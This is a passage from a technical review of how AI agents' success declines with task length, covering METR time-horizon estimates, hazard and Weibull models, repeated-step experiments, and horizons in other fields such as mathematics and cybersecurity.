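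The assumption that Z has the same distribution at every length is more doubtful, since METR's short questions and long projects are very different kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian's own model lets the spread of difficulty vary with human time. In an artificial example where the mix of two kinds of task changes with length, Zhao's estimator gives 0.70 or 0.32, depending on the details, when the true shift is 0.5. Dropping the single-step questions doesn't change the number of frontier intervals below one, so the most obvious change in task type isn't responsible for them. This check does not address the difference between timed and estimated tasks.

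The Weibull form within tasks matters less, because Zhao proves that the shift is at least one doubling at every length for any hazard whose average up to each point in a task never rises. An interval for the shift that lies below one doubling is therefore evidence against every such hazard, including a constant one.

But the estimator still assumes that the success curve across tasks is logistic, and the flat stretch Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes could strongly affect the estimated shift. When Zhao replaced the logistic with a curve that only had to fall as tasks got longer, every interval included 1 and the estimates carried little information. Much of the precision in the table above therefore comes from assuming a logistic curve.

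Triples of runs can test the model, because the curve for three successes should shift log₂ 3 (about 1.58) times as far as the curve for two. The estimates from pairs and triples differ significantly for 5 of 20 agents in TH1.1 and 3 of 31 in TH1.0. Chance alone would produce a significant difference for about one in twenty, so the model seems to be wrong for some agents. It fits frontier agents better, with one significant difference among ten in TH1.1 and none among five in TH1.0.

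Random errors in the human times would increase the measured shift and make a rising hazard harder to detect. Using the noise model from METR's note on modelling choices, Zhao estimates that removing these errors would lower the frontier models' median shift from 0.52 to 0.43 in TH1.1 and from 0.39 to 0.34 in TH1.0. This correction is too large if the true times scatter around the recorded ones, as they would when METR assigns eight hours to seven different research problems, because errors of that kind don't bias the shift.

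### A long task as a short one continued

Even if all these assumptions hold, κ_w describes what happens during a single task only if a task of t minutes behaves like the first t minutes of a longer one (the prefix assumption). Each METR task has only one length, so METR's data can't be used to test this.

The assumption is hard to believe for METR's tasks, because their parts depend on one another. An agent given eight hours of work on a slow trading program may start by reading the code and measuring its speed, a stage when few mistakes are fatal. In a 56-minute task, the agent must finish with a working data converter.

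Without the prefix assumption, a κ_w above 1 means only that an agent's total risk on a task grows faster than in proportion to the task's human time. Suppose the agent has a constant hazard of 0.5 percent per minute throughout any one-hour task and 1 percent per minute throughout any two-hour task, perhaps because larger projects are more intricate from the start. Its success rates are 74 and 30 percent. The rates would be the same if the hazard started at zero in every task and rose steadily, reaching 1 percent per minute after one hour and 2 percent per minute after two. In both cases the total risk quadruples when the length doubles, so κ_w is 2, but the agent becomes more likely to fail as it works only in the second case.

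Zhao suggests that errors may compound within a task, or that the difficulty of tasks may grow faster than the time people need for them. Hamilton (2026) had also mentioned that the strong correlation between difficulty and length complicates the interpretation of METR's results. A fresh start from a checked intermediate result should help if mistakes and confusion build up during a run, but if long projects are harder from the first minute, the agent would still face the same difficulty.

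The estimates are large enough to make a pure build-up of errors a less convincing explanation. GPT-5's shift of 0.30 in TH1.0 corresponds to a κ_w of about 3.3. If GPT-5 completes a task half the time when it is two hours long, it would succeed 93 percent of the time at one hour and 0.1 percent at four. A drop this sharp looks more like a limit on what the agent can do than a gradual build-up of errors, though the interval for GPT-5 also allows a κ_w as low as 1.9.

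Zhao proposes running the same task at several nested lengths, with repeated runs at each, to distinguish between the interpretations. Researchers could also insert errors to see whether the agent recovers.

Researchers can also record when each failure happens if a single act counts as failure. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, does this in a simulated test of patience, which the agent fails if it eats before a wait of about 20 minutes is over. GPT-4o-mini's hazard was low and nearly flat, with occasional late spikes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B failed mostly in the first two or three minutes, while Llama 3.1 8B's hazard peaked early and rose again after minute 14. Waiting involves no accumulating work, so these patterns may not carry over to software projects, but they are a reason not to expect the hazard to move in the same direction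 for every agent.

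## Experiments that lengthen the same task

METR's tasks can't separate the effect of extra steps from that of harder steps or messier conditions, so several research groups have built tasks that repeat one kind of step. The researchers vary the number of steps, N, and record how often a model completes all of them.

If the model completes each step with probability p, whatever happened before, its chance of completing all N is

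S(N) = p^N

This geometric baseline is the constant-hazard model counted in steps instead of minutes. With a per-step accuracy of 99 percent, the success rate falls to 50 percent at 69 steps. At 99.5 percent it takes 138 steps, and at 99.9 percent it takes 693, so small improvements in per-step accuracy can multiply the length of task a model can finish.

A plot of ln S against N is a straight line if the hazard is constant (the baseline), bends downward if the hazard rises, and levels off if it falls. Averaging over unequal tasks or models can only make the line level off, so a downward bend is good evidence of a rising hazard. Lengthening the same task also largely satisfies the prefix assumption, because the first 50 steps of a 100-step task are usually a complete 50-step task.

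Researchers often report the share of correct steps in all runs, including steps after an error. This can mislead, because that share can fall even if the hazard is constant.

### A running sum

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, presented at ICLR 2026, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Because the model is given both the plan (which words to look up) and the knowledge it needs (their numbers), any mistake is an error in execution.

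Of seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, all but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, about half of its runs would still have been free of mistakes after 69 turns. With 96 percent, the same would have been true after 17 turns.

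Models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two supplied numbers. Accuracy fell when they had to add each supplied number to their previous total, and fell faster when they also had to look the number up. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is keeping track of the total while doing something else.

### Errors that breed errors

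Accuracy could fall because the conversation gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even with an entirely correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. This is direct and unusually clean evidence of a rising hazard, because every run reaches turn 100. In an ordinary experiment, only the runs without an error would still count by then, and those might be the easier ones. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed almost perfect with a correct history, so their hazard rose little, if at all, over 100 turns.

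Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy at turn 100 in these very large models too. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They argue that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and that after a page of wrong answers, another wrong answer is likely.

Self-conditioning can't affect the success curve in this experiment, because a run fails at its first mistake. It matters when an agent can repair mistakes, because a run that can still succeed may already contain several errors. If those errors make further ones more likely, the hazard rises as the run goes on.

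Earlier mistakes did not lower the accuracy of models trained to reason before answering. The accuracy of Qwen3's thinking versions at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This may be because the models were trained by reinforcement learning, or because the experiment removed the reasoning of earlier turns from the conversation. Prompting Gemma3 models to think step by step did not help. Instructions to recheck the previous total did not reliably help either, since the checking used up the context window and introduced new arithmetic errors.

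Reasoning also let models process far more words in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the most words a model could add up with at least 80 percent success. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the geometric baseline, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 9,750 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet's to about one in 1,940. The numbers don't strictly have to be added in sequence, so these tasks are less clearly long chains than the turn-by-turn runs.

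Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks to see whether self-conditioning occurs outside the laboratory task. They judged that something similar had happened in roughly 20 percent of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33 percent on the shopping benchmark WebShop, and 48 percent on ALFWorld, a simulated household. They caution that judging whether a step was correct is subjective on such tasks.

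*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that long runs fail mainly because agents don't notice their first error, rather than because they err often. These causes are hard to rank in general, since halving either the error rate or the share of errors left unrepaired would halve the risk of failure at any given point in a run.

### Geometric decline

The clearest support for a constant hazard comes from *seqBench* (2025), a reasoning benchmark whose puzzles have an adjustable number of steps. Success rates fall nearly exponentially as the number of steps grows, as a constant hazard predicts. The fitted curves imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash gets 98.8 percent of steps right and solves half of 59-step puzzles, while Llama 3.2 3B gets only 54 percent of steps right.

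*How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, a preprint, found that a geometric curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but its results are less clear than that count suggests. It covers 10,664 runs by nine models on four families of task. In three families, the model updates account balances, follows a variable through a series of assignments, or applies a series of edits to a short text. In the fourth, ToolQA, an agent follows a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time.

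The only alternatives to the geometric curve were a straight line and a threshold curve, where success stays near 100 percent up to a critical length and then drops. The threshold curve fit best in the other eight combinations. None of the three curves had a gradually rising or falling hazard, so the comparison can't show that the hazard is constant.

The ToolQA results for four of the stronger models look quite unlike what a constant hazard would produce. With a constant hazard, doubling the number of steps should square the success rate.

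| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 16 steps, predicted from 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |

The first three models' success rates fall much faster than predicted between eight and 16 steps. GPT-4o-mini's collapses earlier, between four and eight. All the rates are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs per model at each length, so the smaller gaps between predicted and actual rates could be due to chance, though Qwen2.5-72B's is too large for that.

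The preprint itself says that the hazard accelerates, but its evidence is different and weaker. Average per-step accuracy in long runs falls from 58 percent in the first third to 44 percent in the last. These averages include steps after a first error, and the preprint also reports that agents rarely recover from one. Average accuracy could therefore fall even if the hazard stayed constant. For example, if an agent had a 2 percent chance of a first error at each of 30 steps and got everything wrong afterwards, its average accuracy would be about 90 percent over the first ten steps and 60 percent over the last ten.

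The first error comes roughly a third of the way through a run, which is, if anything, evidence against a rising hazard. If the hazard is constant and about one run in nine finishes without an error, the first error comes, on average, a third of the way through. If the hazard rises in proportion to the steps completed, with the same share of error-free runs, the average is just past halfway. Pooling weak models that fail at once with strong ones could also make the average earlier.

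The preprint projects a success rate of 42 percent on eight-step tasks from an average per-step accuracy of 61 percent, but 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2 percent. The projections may be averages over models and tasks with very different accuracies, and such averages would fall far more slowly as steps are added. However, the preprint describes the projections as following from the single 61 percent average.

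The preprint also tested whether longer conversations cause the failures. Shortening the history the model could see made success fall more steeply with the number of steps, with β rising from about 0.63 to 1.0. Putting all the steps into a single message left the slope almost unchanged. Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, found that shortening the history improved their models' running sums. The results may differ because a running sum needs only the latest total, while a model that tracks several balances can lose information it still needs when earlier turns are removed.

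### Sudden collapse at a critical length

In other experiments, models are almost perfect up to some length and almost useless soon after. Hou and Zhou (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, had models repeat the same simple operation N times. Success fell faster than exponentially for every model and task they studied, and they rejected the hypothesis that errors at different steps are independent. They describe the decline with the formula

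S(N) = exp(−β₀ · N · α^(N−1))

where β₀ is a basic error rate (unrelated to the logistic slope) and α is a factor by which errors accumulate. With α equal to 1, the formula reduces to the geometric baseline. The table shows an invented example with β₀ = 0.001 and α = 1.05, next to a constant hazard that also gives 50 percent success at about 53 steps.

| Steps | Constant hazard | Accumulating errors |
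|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 98% |
| 20 | 77% | 95% |
| 40 | 60% | 76% |
| 60 | 46% | 34% |
| 80 | 35% | 2% |

Someone who tested the accumulating model only on tasks of up to 20 steps would expect it to do well at 80 steps. Poor performance on long tasks is easier to predict when success follows a geometric curve, because failures are already common on short tasks.

A copying test in *SepSeq* (2026) gives an even sharper example. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct correctly copied every list of up to 256 numbers, but only 14 percent of lists of 257 to 512 numbers and none of the longest. If the error rate per number were constant, a model that copied 14 percent of those mid-length lists could copy at most 37 percent of 256-number lists. The thinking version began to fail on shorter lists than the Instruct version, so reasoning before answering doesn't help with every repetitive task.

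*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, extends the pattern to 12 models. The models added numbers of up to 64 digits, checked proofs of up to 80 steps and planned routes of up to 48 moves on a grid. A faster-than-exponential curve fitted the results better than an exponential, a power law or an S-shaped curve, even after a penalty for extra parameters. A second 2026 preprint with the same main title reports similar collapses at depths of 19 to 26 on software, web-navigation and database tasks. It describes its tests on two proprietary models as consistency checks only.

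A sudden drop in success may have a different cause from a gradual build-up of errors. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), a preprint that re-examines five papers often cited for steep decline with length, distinguishes thresholds from smooth decay of the form (1 − ε)^n, where ε is the error rate per step and n is the number of steps. One of the five papers predicts a sudden drop when a task demands more information than the model's output can carry. If that is the cause, each additional step is nearly harmless until the limit, and lowering the error rate per step would barely change where the drop occurs. The two patterns are hard to tell apart in averages, because sudden drops at different lengths for different tasks or models look like a smooth curve when the results are pooled.

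### Longer tasks with less uniform steps

Khanal and colleagues also claim faster-than-geometric decline, in a study closer to ordinary agent work, but their results do not support the claim well. They gave ten models coding, web-research and document tasks in four length groups, for 23,392 runs across two scaffolds. With the basic scaffold, average success was 76 percent on tasks that take a human up to five minutes, 60 percent on those of five to 30 minutes, 51 percent on those of 30 minutes to two hours, and 52 percent on longer ones.

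As evidence, the paper cites two models. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8 percent of the short tasks, and the paper assumes that tasks in the third group are about four times as long. The baseline therefore predicts a success rate of 0.758 to the fourth power, or 33 percent, in that group, but the model achieved 22 percent. Mistral Nemo succeeded on 12 percent of tasks in the second group, where the baseline predicts 29 percent. But under the same fourfold assumption, eight of the ten models, including Mistral Nemo, did better than predicted in the third group. Only Qwen3 30B and GLM-4.5 Air did worse.

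Averaging the models' success rates before applying the baseline formula exaggerates how much slower the decline is than the baseline predicts. Raising the average of 76 percent to the fourth power gives 34 percent, far below the observed 51 percent. Applying the formula to each of the ten models first and then averaging the predictions gives 46 percent, so most of the gap comes from averaging models with different success rates.

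The fourfold assumption is roughly right for the number of actions in coding tasks, since Khanal and colleagues' short examples need four to six steps and their long ones need 15 to 25. It is wrong for the time the tasks take humans, because every task in the third group takes at least six times as long as any task in the first. If agents failed at a constant rate per minute of human time, their success rate on the third group could be at most their short-task rate raised to the sixth power. All ten models did better than that, so success declines more slowly than exponentially with human time. However, the groups contain different tasks, and unequal difficulty could produce the same result.

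Khanal and colleagues attribute the fast decline they see to positively correlated errors, which they say arise because a confused agent stays confused. But such correlation makes success on long tasks more likely than the baseline predicts, as it does in Ord's chain of subtasks. Success falls faster than geometrically only if runs that have gone well so far become more likely to fail.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened existing tasks for their HORIZON benchmark by inserting necessary steps, such as an extra permission check, or by joining several independent tasks into one. Success rates fell most steeply in a robotics simulation where an agent moves coloured cubes with two robot arms. Over four levels of increasing task length, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93 percent to 41, 26 and then 7 percent, and Claude 4 Sonnet's fell from 96 percent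 to 26, 11 and then 4 percent.

If the four levels correspond to one, two, three and four equally hard tasks, the baseline predicts a success rate of 86 percent for GPT-5-mini at the second level, but the observed rate is 41 percent. From each level to the next, GPT-5-mini's success rate falls by a factor of 2.3, then 1.6, then 3.5, and Claude 4 Sonnet's first drop is its largest. With a steadily rising hazard, each drop would be larger than the last. All the rates are multiples of 1/27, consistent with nine tasks run three times each, so these factors are very uncertain.

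Joining tasks also changes the steps. An arm that moves one cube can knock over another, making the second task harder than it would be alone. The agent writes its whole plan in advance, so it can't react when a cube ends up in the wrong place, whereas real agents usually see the results of each action.

Wang and colleagues' choice of starting tasks exaggerates the first drop in success in the web and operating-system parts of the benchmark. They kept only tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a baseline run. A task that the model solves 80 percent of the time has a good chance of passing this filter, and is then treated as one the model always solves. The model would solve two such tasks joined together 64 percent of the time, even with no rise in the hazard.

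### From repeated steps to real work

None of the experiments with repeated steps clearly shows a falling hazard. The hazard ranges from roughly constant, in *seqBench* and in the largest models on a correct running sum, to steeply rising in the copying test. These results agree better with Zhao's estimates from paired runs than with the idea that agents become less likely to fail at each step as they work.

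But these tasks give a model little opportunity to become less likely to fail as it proceeds. It learns nothing from the hundredth word in a running sum that it didn't learn from the first, and one mistake usually makes the result wrong. A coding agent, by contrast, can learn how a project is organised, run tests and undo a bad change. It may be most likely to fail early, when it interprets the instructions. Sinha and colleagues say that improvement on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, partly because real tasks allow many possible actions and several correct plans.

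Some of the failures in these artificial tasks are irrelevant to agents with tools. Most of the experiments test a language model without tools, which must copy 500 numbers one by one, whereas an agent in METR's suite could copy the file with a single command. Many of the models are also weak by current standards. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* appeared in September 2026, but two of its three proprietary models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, date from 2024.

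The experiments also measure task length in steps, while METR's curves use human time, and the two need not grow in proportion. In Khanal and colleagues' benchmark, document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls. Suppose the number of steps grows as human time to the power 0.8, so that doubling the time multiplies the steps by 1.74. An agent with the same chance of failing at every step would then have a Weibull success curve with κ = 0.8, and its hazard per minute of human time would appear to fall as tasks get longer.

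## Success curves in different kinds of work

METR's suite consists almost entirely of computing tasks, so the level (T50), slope and shape of an agent's success curve could all be quite different in other kinds of work. Researchers have measured the level in several fields and the slope in a few, but have hardly tested the shape.

### METR's comparison of existing benchmarks

The broadest comparison is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a July 2025 blog post. METR collected published scores on existing tests of science, mathematics, programming, computer use, video understanding and driving, and ran almost no new experiments. It fitted its usual logistic curve to most of the tests, adding a guessing rate for multiple-choice ones.

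When METR had scores for individual tasks, or for groups such as easy, medium and hard, it estimated both T50 and the slope by maximum likelihood. Many benchmarks have only one published overall score, which many combinations of T50 and slope could produce. For these, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, roughly the average on its own suite, and found the T50 that made the curve's average success rate across the benchmark's task lengths equal the published score.

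The assumed slope of 0.6 is the change in the log-odds of success per doubling of task length. We can infer this unit because METR equates a slope of 0.25 with a 1.28-fold change in the odds per doubling, and e^0.25 is 1.28. Dividing 0.6 by ln 2 (0.693) converts it to a slope per natural-log unit of task length. The result is about 0.87, close to the shared slope of 0.84 implied by METR's later refits.

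The assumption matters most when a score is far from 50 percent. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes ten minutes and an agent solves 80 percent of them. With a slope of 0.87, T50 is 50 minutes. If the true slope is half as steep, T50 is about four hours, and if it is twice as steep, T50 is 22 minutes. On METR's suite, the shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of the full method's, and usually within 25 percent. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems with a much steeper slope, the shortcut made OpenAI's o4-mini look far better than the full method did.

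Many of the human times are rough estimates. For LiveCodeBench, METR's Thomas Kwa assigned 8, 20 and 40 minutes to easy, medium and hard problems, based on how long they had typically taken him when he was preparing for job interviews. For MATH, a collection of competition problems, he timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. For OSWorld, where an agent operates a desktop computer, METR divided the lengths of human demonstrations by 0.72 because people completed only 72 percent of the tasks. METR makes no such correction on its own suite, which may make its software horizons look short by comparison.

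| Kind of work | Test | T50, mid-2025 | Doubling time | Slope (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and research | METR's suite | about 100 minutes | about 4 months | about 0.87 |
| Contest programming | LiveCodeBench | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months | about 2 |
| Contest mathematics | MATH, Mock AIME | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months | similar across models on Mock AIME |
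| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months | nearly flat for the best models |
| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar | assumed, 0.87 |
| Driving | Tesla's self-driving software | – | about 20 months | not estimated |
| Video questions | Video-MME | no meaningful value | – | about 0.2 for one model |

According to the post, hard LiveCodeBench problems would have to take about 40 times as long as easy ones, instead of the assumed five times, for the benchmark's success curve to have the same slope as that of METR's suite. The LiveCodeBench slope is therefore ln 40/ln 5, or about 2.3, times as steep. METR suspects that the hard problems are harder in ways other than length.

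On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, how steeply success declines with task length depends on the model. Length seems to predict GPT-4 Turbo's failures well but those of the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro poorly. One possible reason is that some questions have wrong answer keys, which would make a near-perfect model fail long and short questions alike.

Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain much of why agents have short horizons in computer use. OSWorld reports them in more than 75 percent of sampled failures. They may not explain the similarly short horizons on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's underlying structure.

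For driving, METR counted an hour without the software disengaging as success on an hour-long task. It then multiplied the average time between disengagements by ln 2 to get T50. This assumes a constant hazard, so the driving result can't be evidence for one. Driving would be a good test of the assumption, because the first ten minutes of an hour's drive are much like a ten-minute drive. But the test would need the time of each disengagement, and METR had only averages. Most of these were reported by drivers, who may use the software only where they expect it to work.

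These levels are well out of date. On METR's software tasks, the longest T50 has since risen from about 100 minutes to at least 16 hours, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. Later studies of mathematics and cybersecurity also report horizons measured in hours.

### Flat curves

Success on video questions falls slowly as the videos get longer. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82 percent of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67 percent on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR calculates that the model's success rate would fall below 50 percent only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes.

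Much of a long video may be irrelevant to the question, so METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which marks the segments needed for each answer. Doubling the length of those segments lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, which was within the margin of error. METR suspects that longer videos don't require more steps, since the questions stay about the same length. Video length is also a poor measure of how long a person would need, because a person can skip through a recording.

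A hypothetical example shows how a flat success curve affects the time horizon. Suppose an agent attempts equal numbers of tasks at each of five lengths in two kinds of work, and succeeds on 60 percent of them overall in both. The slope of the success curve is 1 in the first kind of work and 0.1 in the second.

| Human time | Steep domain | Flat domain |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 95% | 65% |
| 20 minutes | 85% | 63% |
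| 1 hour | 66% | 60% |
| 3 hours | 39% | 57% |
| 10 hours | 16% | 54% |
| Average | 60% | 60% |
| T50 | 1.9 hours | 60 hours |
| T80 | 29 minutes | 0.2 seconds |

T50 separates tasks the agent usually completes from tasks it usually fails in the steep domain, but in the flat domain it lies far beyond the longest task, and the agent's chances are nearly the same on both sides of it. A better agent that averaged 62 percent success would have a T50 of 2.2 hours in the steep domain and about 137 hours in the flat one. METR's shortcut for benchmarks with only an overall score would give the original agent a horizon of about two hours in both domains.

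A flat curve means that the time a task takes humans doesn't predict how hard it is for the agent, though the tasks may still differ in difficulty. The agent's time horizon is then a poor guide to which tasks it can do.

A horizon is therefore meaningful only where success falls clearly with human time over the range of lengths tested. METR drops a benchmark from its main comparison if more than half the models have slopes below 0.25 per doubling, or 0.36 in natural-log units. This rule is lenient, because at a slope of 0.36, T80 is about one forty-seventh of T50.

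Nguyen and Fithian call this condition predictiveness. They check it by plotting each task's estimated difficulty against the logarithm of its human time and comparing the trend with a reference line, which has the slope expected if human time accounted for half of the variation in difficulty. They judge human time to be a strong predictor on METR's software suite as a whole, apart from the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. If difficulty varies widely but human time doesn't predict it, some other measure of the tasks may do better. They also ask for comparability, meaning that a tenfold increase in the horizon should represent about the same gain in ability wherever it starts.

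### Text tasks from ordinary jobs

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covers the widest range of occupations. It reports tests of 41 language models on 12,078 written tasks based on O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. Workers with experience of the job estimated how long each task takes a person and rated the models' answers. An answer counted as a success if the worker thought a manager would accept it without edits, and 60 percent of the 60,845 answers met this standard.

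Success hardly depended on task length. The fitted slope is 0.27 per tenfold increase in human time, or 0.12 in natural-log units. The curve crosses 50 percent at about 100 hours. It crosses 80 percent at about three seconds, but only about one task in a hundred takes less than six minutes.

Mertens and colleagues also fitted a separate curve for each of 22 groups of occupations. Success fell significantly with length in 11 of them. These are some of the slopes, converted to natural-log units:

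| Occupations | Success rate | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 66% | 0.17 |
| Architecture and engineering | 55% | 0.15 |
| Computer and mathematical | 56% | 0.13 |
| Management | 56% | 0.12 |
| Office and administrative support | 64% | 0.06 |
| Health care practitioners and technical | 65% | 0.03, not significant |
| Legal | 50% | −0.03, not significant |

No group comes near METR's threshold of 0.36. The computer and mathematical group does the work closest to METR's tasks, yet its slope is only about a seventh as steep as METR's. Occupation alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the slopes are so flat.

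The test's format probably explains part of this. GPT-5 wrote each task as a self-contained description of about 150 words, and the models replied once, in at most 700 words, without opening files or running programs. The workers estimated that the computer and mathematical tasks would take an average of 20 hours. A 700-word answer may cover only a small part of what a person would do in that time, and it gives an agent few chances to make mistakes along the way. The results are therefore weak evidence of how agents would perform on the full jobs.

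Mertens and colleagues considered several other explanations for why their curve is flatter than METR's. METR's suite includes very short tasks that models almost always solve, but removing the shortest ones lowered the slope of METR's pooled data only slightly, from 1.08 to 0.99 per tenfold increase in task length (0.47 to 0.43 in natural-log units). Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the curve, but a typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference. Fitting each model separately didn't generally give steeper curves either. They think the kind of task matters more, since METR's tasks tend to have definite right answers.

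Newer models had higher success rates by similar amounts on short and long tasks, and the slope did not change. This agrees with METR's finding that time horizons at different success thresholds grow at similar rates. Fitting a Weibull curve instead of a logistic one gave a similarly flat result.

Flat curves also make progress look deceptively fast when it is measured by horizons. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the task length at any given success rate doubled every 2.7 months between spring 2024 and summer 2025, compared with every 131 days (about 4.3 months) on METR's suite since 2023. But with a slope of 0.12, that doubling time means the odds of success on a task of fixed length rose only about 1.4-fold a year, compared with about fivefold on METR's suite, where the slope is 0.84. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the success rate, which rose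 by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

### Mathematics problems

Holmes and Schmitt tested the exponential curve directly on Project Euler, a website of mathematics problems that each have one numerical answer and usually take both an insight and a program to solve. In a June 2026 preprint, they analysed 3,840 attempts at 50 recent problems by 26 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, sometimes with additional software.

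For each configuration, the problems were sorted by human time and divided into six equal groups, and the success rate was averaged within each group. Under a constant hazard, the logarithm of the success rate falls in a straight line from zero as human time increases. Across the 22 configurations with enough problems, the median R² for such a line was 0.92. It was 0.994 for GPT-5.4 but only 0.47 for GPT-5.1.

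This is modest support for the exponential. Many different curves would fit six steadily falling averages closely, and Holmes and Schmitt report no R² for a logistic curve to compare with. They also had to leave out groups in which a configuration solved nothing, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, though those groups are evidence of how quickly success falls on the hardest problems. Dividing the problems into five groups instead of eight lowered GPT-5.4's estimated half-life from 5.0 to 3.8 hours.

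Holmes and Schmitt's logistic fits suggest that success often falls faster than an exponential curve would. The slopes below are calculated from their T50 and T80 values for the three strongest models.

| Model | T50 | T80 | T50/T80 | Implied slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.3 hours | 1.35 hours | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.4 hours | 1.27 hours | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.6 hours | 1.30 hours | 2.0 | 2.0 |

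Across the 17 models tested without additional software, the implied slopes range from 1.2 to 2.9, with a median of 1.9, about twice the usual slope on METR's suite. A constant hazard implies a T50/T80 ratio of 3.1. GPT-5.4 almost matches this, but the other 16 models have smaller ratios, which suggests that their hazard rises with human time. On METR's suite, most agents have ratios above 3.1, which suggests a falling hazard. However, there is little evidence from long problems. For each of the three strongest models, only three or four of the 50 problems take longer than the model's T50. The 90 percent interval for GPT-5.4's T50 is 2.7 to 10 hours.

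The weakest part of the study is its measure of human time. Project Euler records how long after a problem's publication each person submits the right answer, which includes any delay before they start. Holmes and Schmitt therefore use the geometric mean of the five fastest times, because those solvers probably started immediately. These solvers are exceptionally quick, and some may have used AI tools, so an hour of their time isn't equivalent to an hour of a METR contractor's.

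The choice of five solvers has a large effect. GPT-5.4's T50 is 2.7 hours with only the fastest solver and 107 hours with the fastest 50, and the slope drops from 1.2 to 0.76. For the other two models in the table, the slope stays above 1 regardless of the number of solvers.

Extra software raised GPT-5's T50 from 0.56 to 1.44 hours. Some setups with this software could submit several answers within one attempt and receive feedback on whether each was right, so part of the gain may come from repeated guessing.

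### Cybersecurity

Horizons in cybersecurity started well below those in software. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five benchmarks and found a T50 of six minutes for the best models of mid-2025, compared with about 100 minutes on METR's suite. Later that year, Peters acknowledged in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) that each model had made only one attempt per task, that the human times relied heavily on AI-assisted estimates, and that all the longer tasks came from hacking competitions.

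A 2026 study by Lyptus Research, which involved ten security professionals, found much higher T50s. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had T50s of about three hours when limited to two million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Opus 4.6 has a T50 of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks, though the two studies differ in their tasks, human completion times and token limits.

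The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) focuses on T80. In the tasks described in its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), a model must find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. Over a third of the task times come from timing experts, and the rest are estimates. AISI runs each model in a simple scaffold with at most 2.5 million tokens per task and estimates T80 from the success rates. It calculates margins of error from 1,000 resamples of the tasks and runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, T80 is 16 minutes.

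In February 2026, AISI estimated that T80 had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were later well above the trend.

AISI doesn't report a slope for its success curve. In November 2025, it estimated the same doubling time, eight months, for T50 and T80, so the ratio between them seems to have stayed about constant, but the size of that ratio is unknown.

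The token limit may also make the curve steeper. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit, so its failures on that task seem to come from running out of tokens. If long tasks generally need more tokens, the limit causes more failures on them than on short ones. But without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

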